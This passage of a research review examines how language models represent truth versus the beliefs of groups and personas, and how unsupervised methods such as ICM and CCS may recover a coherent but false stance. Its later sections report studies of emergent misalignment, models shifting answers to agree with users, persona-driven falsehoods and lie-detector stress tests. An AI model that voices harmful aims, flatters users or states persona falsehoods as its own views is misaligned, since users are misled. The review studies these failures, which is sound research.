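Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, have since used ICM to recover opinions on purpose. They ran it on survey questions separately for each of 13 countries and for Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States. They then gave the labels to a Llama model as examples and had it predict each group's answers to other questions. The model's accuracy was 71.7 percent for the countries and 81.9 percent for the political groups, compared with 71.2 and 81.0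 percent when the examples were real survey answers.

When Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test with equally accurate but less coherent labels, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points on both surveys. Coherence therefore makes examples more effective even when there is no fact for them to match. Because the researchers specified the group, the result does not show that ICM would arrive at a national or partisan stance undirected. But it does mean that many such stances are coherent enough for ICM to find, so a high score is not evidence that the labels are true.

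*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested ICM on everyday moral judgments from crowd workers. ICM had to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false, and the items did not name a group whose opinion was wanted. Its labels still matched the crowd's at least 81 percent of the time on each of four models. The crowd's view was the intended answer here, but matching the crowd would be a failure on a factual question that the crowd gets wrong.

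### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a theory of why ICM and similar methods improve accuracy. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, all earlier items and their answers)

If the model's predictions follow the rules of probability, this is the log probability of the whole set, and the order of the questions doesn't affect it. Language models follow these rules only approximately.

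An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p, so a message with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/4 takes two. −χ is therefore the number of bits needed to write all the answers in a code based on the model's expectations. The most coherent answers are the ones with the shortest description in that model's code.

A coherent set of answers can include some that are not the most probable individually. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces. Suppose 35 percent of people have mustard on burgers, more than have mayonnaise, and 35 percent have ketchup on fries. If 30 percent have mayonnaise on both but only 17.5 percent combine mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, mayonnaise on both takes fewer bits to describe (1.74 rather than 2.51). A search for coherence can therefore correct a popular mistake if the true answer fits better with the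 others, but it can also replace a true answer with a false one that fits better.

ICM predicts each label from all the others, whereas χ uses only the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to favor similar answers when there are many questions, because once the model has seen enough examples, a few more hardly change its predictions.

Their central result is a limit on how much accuracy on labeled examples can differ from accuracy on all questions. With N labeled examples and a description of L bits, the difference is at most

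√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

with probability 1 − δ. For a description of 100 bits, 10,000 labeled examples and 95 percent confidence, this comes to about ten percentage points. A shorter description makes the limit tighter. But if N is zero the formula guarantees nothing, and ICM uses no labeled examples.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the supervision comes from the enormous amount of text the model learned from in pretraining. They conjecture that, with a suitable number of new questions, maximizing coherence alone amounts to fitting that text while keeping the description short. They support this with a heuristic argument, not a proof.

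The theory also treats the pretraining text as a sample of the correct answers. But a pretrained model approximates what people write, so if people often believe and write something false, a better approximation will reproduce the falsehood more faithfully. In that case, guaranteeing that answers agree with the text does not guarantee that they are true.

### When a false stance is simpler

Qiu and colleagues think their method is unlikely to settle on a conspiracy theory, because such a theory contradicts much of what a pretrained model has learned and so takes more bits to describe. One of their experiments supports the idea that falsehoods are harder to fit together. They prompted GPT-5 to write both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to mathematics problems, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive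 solutions when it scored each solution alone, but honest solutions to related problems made one another more predictable than deceptive ones did. A set of lies based on a single false theory would be a harder test than these prompted falsehoods.

Common misconceptions are also a harder case than conspiracy theories, because they agree with a lot of ordinary text. Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may end in a coherent but false set of answers if the truth is no more coherent than an average set drawn from the model. But a search that keeps only the most coherent set would find the truth only if it were more coherent than every other set, not just the average one.

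Labels from a false stance can have a shorter description than true labels, even if the model initially assigns that stance a very low probability. Suppose a model initially makes truthful answering a thousand times more probable than answering as some character. Specifying the character then takes about 10 extra bits, but only once. If each of the character's answers has a probability of 0.9 and each truthful answer 0.8, as in the earlier example, each of the character's answers takes 0.17 fewer bits. After 59 answers, this saving outweighs the initial 10 bits. ICM may not count even those 10 bits, because the other labels in the prompt already make the stance clear.

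Qiu and colleagues observed something similar with style. They repeatedly regenerated Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time showing the model the other answers. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, even though those were outnumbered. One explanation of photosynthesis came to include the phrase "a sacred invitation". Qiu and colleagues chose this setup because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other setups gave less consistent results.

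In one case in the survey experiments, more coherent labels were less accurate. For Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, where ICM had done worst, Mahbub and colleagues fixed four labels per country to the real survey answers and ran the search again. Coherence fell in all three countries while accuracy rose, by more than 30 percentage points for Nigeria.

Whether truth usually has the shorter description depends on how models learn from conflicting text in pretraining. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent. When the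 errors all followed one false rule, models of four sizes showed no preference for the truth, giving the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 percent. The shortfall from 50 arose mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

Krestnikov also tested description length, using false rules that required the model to store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models favor whatever is shorter to describe, the correct solution's share should have risen as the false rule became longer. In the 86-million-parameter model, that share was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent, which shows a slight preference for truth but not the expected rise. The experiment does not support compression as the reason models favor true answers. However, these models were trained only on mathematics, with truth and error equally common, whereas in ordinary text a fact is connected to many others that a false rule would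 also have to explain.

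## Why a text predictor might represent truth prominently

Pretraining adjusts a language model only to predict text, so it encourages tracking what is true only if this improves the model's predictions. It plausibly does, because a writer who gets one fact right will probably get the next one right too, and a model that can tell reliable texts from unreliable ones can predict both better. However, tracking what reliable people write may improve predictions just as much, and reliable people are sometimes wrong.

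### An argument from correct answers

Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, argued that a language model might represent truth even for questions no human can answer. Suppose a very capable model can work out the answers to some of these questions, and a prompt lists several of them, each followed by its correct answer. The most likely continuation is another correct answer, so a good enough predictor should produce one, and to do that it has to detect that the earlier answers are correct. The truth of a text then helps predict what comes next, much as the sentiment of a review's first paragraph helps predict the second. Models already represent sentiment in a simple way, and Burns expected them to represent truth similarly.

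The argument assumes an unusual prompt, since pretraining text contains few correct answers to questions that nobody can answer. In most text, the writer's beliefs predict the words better than the truth does. Burns proposed a prompt that makes it plausible that a truthful writer with superhuman knowledge produced the text, so that the model's own best estimate of the truth would help it predict the words. Burns also considered a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. The writers of next year's articles will know things that nobody knows today, so predicting their words well requires forecasting events well.

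One of Burns's more serious worries was that a model might have knowledge without connecting it to sentences, as a network can play chess well without evaluating whether "White is winning" is true. A language model might similarly use superhuman knowledge in its predictions without evaluating whether any sentence about the subject is true. Burns thought this problem was solvable, because getting a model to evaluate a sentence internally seemed much easier than getting it to report the result, and a probe needs only the evaluation. He also guessed that the models of the time represented little more than what a person would say is true, and his argument was about later models.

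### Whether truth is simple to decode

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the vault story, agreed that a model shown correct answers would continue with correct answers and would in some sense represent their truth. But a network can contain information that takes a lot of computation to extract. Christiano thinks the important question is whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". The second rule includes the human simulator, because when people supply the labels, the answer with the lowest loss is the one they would give. As with the two reporters for the vault, a preference for simple rules will favor whichever is simpler.

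If truth lies along a single direction, honest reporting is simpler than almost any way of cheating. But then a probe trained on labeled easy questions should also find the truth, provided the training favors simple probes. Christiano therefore thought success depends mainly on how simply a model represents truth, and much less on whether the method uses labels. He found it harder to see why the representation would be simple when the model understands something that people don't, since human text has no sentences that already express that understanding.

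Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth is simpler, at least for some time past human level. Burns gave a probability of about 75 to 80 percent to his own hypothesis that models will represent truth simply, either by default or after an easy change to the prompt or the training. He guessed that Christiano's figure might be 60 percent. Most of Burns's probability came from cases that need such a change, so even he was not confident that an unmodified model would represent truth simply. These informal estimates concerned only whether a simple representation exists. An unsupervised search also needs truth to be more salient than other consistent features.

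### How co-occurrence can produce a truth code

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a truth direction can arise from prediction alone. The paper uses a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and assumes that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones.

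The evidence offered for this assumption comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. About 2 percent of the events with a definite label had not happened. Two events from the same article had both not happened about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because an article can accurately report that something did not happen.

Each training example for the small transformer consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the examples both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorized the facts still does not know whether to expect the correct second attribute, but the first pair tells it. With many possible attributes, this information reduces the average loss on the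 second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is one bit when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99 in 100 are.

The trained model obtains this information as follows:

1. When it reads a subject, it adds the attribute it has memorized for that subject to its activations. For "capital of France", it adds "Paris".
2. When it reads the actual attribute, it subtracts that attribute. It makes a similar comparison between the actual subject and the one that usually goes with the attribute.
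3. If the attribute is "Paris", the additions and subtractions cancel. If it is "Rome", they leave a remainder. With every weight set to one, the remainder has a squared length of 0 for a true pair and 4 for a false one.
4. A normalization step then rescales the activations to a fixed length. After a true pair there is no remainder, so everything else grows, including the expected attribute of the second subject. After a false pair the remainder takes up part of the length, and the expected attribute shrinks.

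The model therefore predicts the second attribute more confidently after a true pair than after a false one. The same normalization lets a linear probe detect truth. Before normalization, the false pairs surround the true ones in many directions, so no flat boundary can separate them. Afterwards, the components that all examples share are larger for true pairs, and a probe can measure their size. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in this model, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute without normalization.

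In a version where all the weights were trained and 99 percent of examples were true, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of data. For a long time, it still predicted the correct second attribute even after a false first pair. The truth code appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around when the model became less confident after false pairs. Somewhat larger transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two stages. Each of these models learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment does not show that a single code would develop for all subjects.

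Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on sentences about which language someone speaks. The model gave the correct language about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. This fits the theory, but Ravfogel and colleagues present the small transformer as a proof of concept and expect that other mechanisms can also produce a truth direction.

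### When most of the text is wrong

For the small transformer, the correct attribute is the one that most often follows the subject in training. Its truth code therefore measures agreement with most of the training text. If most texts describe the far side of the Moon as dark, the model memorizes "dark". A sentence saying that the far side gets sunlight then doesn't match what the model memorized, so the code marks it as false.

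Krestnikov varied the proportion of wrong text. When one consistent false rule produced 60 percent of the solutions to mathematics problems, the model assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs. This rose to 90 percent of pairs when the rule produced 80 percent of the solutions. Random errors had a weaker effect. When only 20 percent of the solutions were correct and the rest contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct solution 36 percent of the probability. So a wrong majority is most damaging when its errors are consistent, as in a popular misconception.

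Ordinary text could counteract this, because a writer who knows that the far side of the Moon gets sunlight probably also avoids other common mistakes. The false statements in Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments were random, so their models did not need to distinguish well-informed writers from a mistaken majority. A model trained on ordinary text would predict better if it learned this distinction, and it could then represent what well-informed people say separately from what most texts say.

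### Truthful sources as a group

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to recognize writers who are usually right. These writers may share features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could group them into a truthful persona and, once it places a text in this group, assign higher probability to true statements on other subjects.

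They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early assistant model, on truthful answers to 80 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA. On the remaining questions, the share of answers that people judged truthful rose from 32 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 7 percent. The questions cover mostly unrelated facts, so the model had probably learned which kind of source to imitate. It may also have learned the shortcut of answering "no", which is often right because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the share only from 54 to 59 percent, within the margin of error.

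A second experiment shows that the grouping of sources matters. Joshi and colleagues invented arithmetic operators that each had a true and a false meaning, so the same operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. They trained small transformers on equations from several named sources. They then tested the models on a source that had been reliable on three operators, using a fourth operator that had never appeared with that source in training. If the training data contained a group of sources that were reliable on every operator, the models predicted the true answer. Without such a group, they predicted a false answer, because the most similar source in the training data was wrong about the fourth operator. The training data still included the true meaning of every operator, but no common feature connected the true answers.

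In the models that had a truthful group, linear probes on the activations before the model answered recovered the true answer 92 to 100 percent of the time and the false one 79 to 96 percent, whichever source the equation came from. A model that learns truth by modeling its sources may therefore represent the false answer in a form almost as easy to recover as the true one.

Joshi and colleagues count a text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept. A model with such a truthful persona could avoid popular misconceptions but would repeat the experts' mistakes. They acknowledge that models could not extend the persona to contexts where the training data contains no true statements. Burns, in contrast, hoped that a model could extend truthfulness to questions whose true answers nobody has written down.

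### Transfer between sets of statements

If a probe has found truth, it should also work on subjects it was not trained on. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested this on Llama 2 models with simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They trained probes on one or two of these sets and tested them on the rest. In the two larger models, every type of probe they tried, including CCS, correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words after training only on number comparisons.

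They also tested whether their probes were only tracking how probable a sentence was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where false statements tended to be more probable than true ones. The models therefore represented something related to truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

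Shifting the activations along a probe's direction could also change whether the model labeled a statement true or false. Marks and Tegmark took the direction from the average activation of false statements to that of true ones, using a set of city statements and their negations. They then shifted the 13-billion-parameter model's activations along it for statements about Spanish words. This produced 85 percent of the change needed for the model to label false statements true as confidently as it did actual true ones. Shifting true statements the opposite way produced 97 percent of the corresponding change toward false. A direction that CCS found in the same city data produced 31 and 73 percent, respectively. A direction can thus classify statements well without being the one that most influences the model's label.

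Truth was also salient in these experiments. In the larger models, the true and false statements in each set separated along the first two principal components. But Marks and Tegmark had constructed the sets to vary little in other ways, so few other features could have been as salient. They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief using simple, uncontroversial statements.

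### More than one direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, one of the problems that Levinstein and Herrmann had found. In several Gemma and Llama models, they found that two directions were needed to describe truth. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

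where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so only for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones.

| Statement | Along t_G | Along t_P |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | + | + |
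| Paris is in Japan. | − | − |
| Paris is not in France. | − | + |
| Paris is not in Japan. | + | − |

The last column shows that t_P tracks whether the place names belong together, regardless of the word "not". The comparison in Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformer would produce the same feature if it were also unaffected by "not".

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along t_G − t_P, so the probe's response to it is proportional to

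(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe cannot distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is stronger, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true. Using labeled affirmative and negated statements, Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions and classified simple statements with 94 percent accuracy.

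A search without labels may find t_P first. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, took pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and looked for the direction along which the two sentences differed most, without using labels for which was true. On familiar facts in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, that direction scored a random true sentence above a random false one 94 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a probe trained on labels. When Vicidomini added negated pairs, the direction of greatest difference was almost parallel to t_P, with a cosine of 0.96, and had a cosine of only 0.16 with t_G. General truth was still readable in this model, since t_G correctly ranked negated statements 95 percent of the time, but it was less salient than whether the words belonged together.

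Scores also depend on the subject matter. On a mix of obscure facts and TruthfulQA items, Vicidomini's label-free direction scored 64 percent on the same measure, while the labeled probe scored 84 percent. Unlike a single direction, the labeled probe can combine several directions that each work for some subjects.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that language models have both general and specialized truth directions. They trained a separate probe on Llama 3.3 for each of five types of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, ethical judgments and facts within fiction. Each probe also worked well on the other four types. A direction that fits both "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" cannot depend only on what is true in the real world. It may track agreement with the relevant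 body of text, as the co-occurrence account would predict.

The same probes did little better than guessing when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on every kind, so a general direction existed, but finding it required labeled examples of each. The separation was smaller in the pretrained models than in the assistants made from them.

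Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, found ranges of directions that influence a model's judgments of truth. They searched for several perpendicular directions together, then tested random mixtures of them, which form a cone. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, removing any direction sampled from a five-dimensional cone made the model reject true statements it had accepted. The results were less consistent in smaller models. However, Yu and colleagues had optimized these directions to switch the model's answer between "Yes" and "No", so some may control the choice of word more than any judgment about truth.

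Ying and colleagues also tested whether a model uses its general truth direction. They shifted the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along different truth directions while it compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the specialized directions slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, but the general one slightly reduced it, perhaps because it also reflected whether the model was agreeing with a user. Burns expected truth to be prominent because it is useful for prediction, so his argument applies less strongly to a general direction that the model hardly uses.

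## How models represent what people and characters believe

Knowing what a writer believes often helps a model predict text more than knowing what is true does. People disagree about politics, religion and medicine, and their mistakes follow patterns, so a model that recognizes a writer's outlook can predict many of the writer's claims, whether or not they are true. Pretraining should therefore favor models that represent what many groups and individuals believe as well as what is true. Each of these stances may be coherent enough for an unsupervised search to return it.

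### Why tracking beliefs improves prediction

Suppose that two political parties dispute a long list of factual questions, and that each party is right about half of them, with no pattern to which half. Nine in ten claims by a party's supporters follow the party line. A model that knows nothing about a writer can only give each side of a question a probability of one half, which costs one bit per claim. Once the model knows the party, the average cost falls to

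H(0.9) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Knowing the party therefore saves about 0.53 bits per claim. The model can also infer the party from the text. One earlier claim identifies it correctly with 90 percent probability, so the next claim follows the same party's line as the earlier one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which saves 0.32 bits.

Knowing only whether the earlier claim was true doesn't help predict the next one, because a writer who was right about one question is equally likely to be right or wrong about the next. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their small transformer on text with the opposite pattern, in which one true statement made another more likely and there were no parties. Ordinary text contains both patterns, and truth is probably the better predictor in an encyclopedia and party the better one in an argument.

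The views of a political party, a religion, a school of medicine or a well-known commentator are also coherent in the sense used here, since anyone who has read a few of them can guess most of the others.

However, the argument only shows that a model should represent a party's view while reading a supporter's text. An unsupervised search usually uses plain questions with no sign of who is answering. A model could predict text well by storing thousands of stances in its weights and computing only those relevant to the context. A probe may then be able to read only a few stances from the model's activations on a given question, and the number would depend on the prompt.

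### The assistant as one persona among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI assistants. In one of its examples, a pretrained model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes, what David wants and what is true. A model that learns to do this for many kinds of people learns a range of personas, characters whose manner and opinions it can take on. Marks and colleagues propose that later training refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users are mostly talking to that persona.

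The formal statement of the persona selection model has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a probability distribution over personas, including different hypotheses about what the Assistant is like.
2. Later training examples act as evidence. Hypotheses that predict the Assistant's response in an example gain probability, and those that predict the opposite lose it.
3. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation so far can change which version of the Assistant the model simulates.
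4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

The updating in part 2 resembles Bayes' rule,

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

where h is a hypothesis about the Assistant, x a prompt and y the response. It offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to express harmful aims on unrelated subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a malicious Assistant a probability of 1 percent. A malicious Assistant would write insecure code half the time, and a helpful one 1 percent of the time. A single example of insecure code then raises the probability of malice to about 34 percent. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, a helpful Assistant would have written it too, and the example would say almost nothing about malice. Marks and colleagues cite experiments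 in which adding such a request to the training prompts did prevent the broad misalignment. Even so, they think it would be too strong to describe later training as nothing but this kind of updating.

Beliefs can change together in the same way. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and its outputs then also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the 19th century. Bird names imply nothing about the number of states, but both belong to the outlook of a writer from that period, so training on a small part of that outlook brought in another part.

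Marks and colleagues also describe research on model internals that found an "Assistant axis", a direction in activation space that separates assistant-like personas from others. The same axis exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. An assistant's activations thus appear to draw on representations the model had already learned for describing people.

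The persona selection model leaves open whether the Assistant's beliefs are the language model's best estimate of the truth. Marks and colleagues compare the language model to the author of a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know that this is false and want the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. If a language model similarly represents both the truth and its persona's false claim, a probe might recover the truth. If the model shares the persona's mistake, it has no more accurate belief for a probe to recover.

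Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side of a conversation in which a coin toss would decide whether the user posed a probability problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water. The model assigned 88 percent to the outcome that led to the probability problem and 1 percent to the other. Over 50 variants of the test, the pretrained version typically assigned about 50 percent to each outcome. The Assistant's preferences had influenced the user's text. If its beliefs carry over in the same way, a search run on an assistant may return the Assistant's stance even when the text contains no assistant.

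### Reading two beliefs from the same activations

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, represents a character's belief separately from the facts of a story. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about what the pitcher contains, and labeled it true or false from Noor's point of view and from that of an all-knowing observer.

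| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor | True for the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk. | yes | yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk. | no | no |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk. | no | yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk. | yes | no |

The researchers trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Probes could detect the observer's view from many heads in all but the earliest layers. For the character's view, probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. On some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four rows of the table.

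Judging from the table, the observer's view may be easier to find because it depends only on whether the statement matches the pitcher's final contents. Noor's view also depends on whether she saw the swap. It agrees with the observer's if she did and is the opposite if she didn't. A linear probe cannot combine the two facts this way itself, so the model must have already computed Noor's view for the probe to find it.

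Zhu and colleagues then shifted the model's activations to test whether it uses these representations. The unmodified model correctly answered what the character believed 95 percent of the time when the character had seen the change, and 33 percent of the time when the character had not.

| Direction of the shift | Character saw the change | Character missed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 |
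| Away from "true for the observer" | 84 | 49 |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85 | 66 |

The direction for the character's belief had little effect by itself, possibly because the observer's view outweighed it. The combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs but somewhat reduced it on true ones. Its effect also partly carried over to other tasks. For example, accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do next rose from 30 to 40 percent.

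Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief, but it is the truth within a story. The narrator has just stated that truth, so this is a favorable case for it. The probes were also trained with labels. Still, the observer's view and the character's belief both had a simple representation, and that of the observer's view was much more widespread. This may be partly because the model was weak and usually answered with the facts when asked for a mistaken belief. GPT-4 got about 98 percent of such beliefs right in the same test, and a model that reliable may also represent other people's beliefs more prominently.

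### Factuality scores that reverse during a conversation

Noor is a character whom the model reads about. When the model plays a character itself, its own truth direction may be affected. Lampinen and colleagues, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3, in the version with 27 billion parameters. They trained a probe with labels on yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, reading the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". To measure how well the probe separated right from wrong answers, they used the margin

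M = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability and the sum runs over the questions q. A negative margin means that wrong answers score higher overall.

The probe failed a simple first test, in which Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of questions with wrong answers. On new science questions, the margin became negative. The probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, always labeling the factually correct answer as true.

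They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model talks about the power of chakras, centers of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions, and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same in both, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative, even with the new probe.

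The model's answers changed too. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts. Accuracy on the consciousness questions fell from 86 to 36 percent. Those questions include whether the model has subjective experiences, so their answers are more debatable and the chakra conversation is the clearer case.

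Several variations suggest that the role matters more than the subject:

- When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- After the chakra conversation, a further exchange in which the model criticized its own earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back, though it did not become positive.
- A science fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun had very little effect. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as Gemma had somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations.

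In the story tests, the model had written fiction at a user's request, whereas in the conversations it appeared to have made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the reversals as a result of role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows.

CCS was no more robust. Its probes usually answered the topic questions better than chance when the questions were asked on their own, and usually worse than chance after the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues did not train CCS on activations from inside the conversations, where the persona's stance might have been the most salient one and CCS could have learned it with a low loss.

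Lampinen and colleagues also looked for a direction that would push the model towards answering "yes". Shifting the activations along this direction worked as intended when nothing came before the question, and roughly as intended after the consciousness conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same shift pushed the model towards "no". The direction came from the activations before the answer, so the test does not show what role the factuality scores play. They have not identified the mechanism behind the reversals.

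### Historical personas and their false beliefs

Sturgeon and colleagues found much smaller changes. They gave Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they collected 120 false claims that the persona would have believed and 120 on similar topics that it would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. Since all the claims are false, if only the believed ones score higher, the persona's opinion must have made the difference.

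They tried several ways of producing a persona. The simplest were a written description in the prompt and a list of biographical facts. They also trained models on 300 in-character answers. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, first trains the model to prefer answers that fit a description of the persona's voice and worldview, then trains it on the persona's reflections about itself. For comparison, they tested models they had made emergently misaligned by training them on bad medical advice.

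To compare the trained models, the researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true statements averaged 1. They also tested how firmly each model held to a false claim by having it state the claim and then either replying that many experts disagree or asking a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Rise towards true | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
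|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the falsehoods that the persona believed scored 0.43 on this scale, while true statements that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86. The model spoke as the persona 98 percent of the time when asked about its identity, so the small rise does not mean that the training failed to produce the persona. The model often withdrew the false claim while staying in character.

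The figures in the first column don't all measure the same thing. The 0.28 figure is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, not for the beliefs of historical personas. Sturgeon and colleagues report 0.124 both as a rise and as a difference between believed and rejected falsehoods, and that difference grows to 0.201 in a later layer. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact ratios.

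The same study also reports much larger figures on a different scale, the probe's raw scores. Its "protection gap" measures how much more the scores rose, or how much less they fell, for falsehoods the persona believes than for those it rejects. The gap is 0.93 for training on in-character answers and 0.86 for a description in the prompt. In one layer, the description in the prompt lowered the score of believed falsehoods by 0.91 and that of rejected falsehoods by 1.88, which gives a gap of 0.97 even though both moved away from "true". A gap therefore shows that a persona's opinions influence the probe's scores, but not that the model has come to represent those opinions as true.

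Open Character Training went further than the lighter methods by also lowering the scores of modern truths that the persona would have rejected. Models trained this way denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The lighter methods had no clear effect of this kind.

Emergent misalignment changed the scores of some falsehoods much more than others. In the Llama model, scores rose by 0.16 for conspiracy theories and 0.29 for denials of atrocities, but by only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. The training data consisted of medical advice, so the model had not simply memorized these claims. This pattern fits the idea that beliefs change together as parts of a stance. The model's behavior was less selective. It defended false claims of every kind, including ordinary errors.

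The most direct evidence for rival stances comes from another probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues trained with labels. It separated falsehoods that personas would believe from those they would reject with 95 percent accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003, so what a persona would accept seems to have its own simple representation. However, the probe may have partly learned a difference between the kinds of claims used, because the believed claims came mainly from superseded theories, while many of the rejected ones were made up.

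### Lie detectors and the default belief

Role-play raises the question of what should count as a lie. If a model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, its statement agrees with the persona but not with what the model says outside the role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie relative to the model's default belief, which is the stance the ordinary assistant consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. By this definition, the flat-earther's statement is a lie, because it exposes users to the same falsehood whatever the reason behind it.

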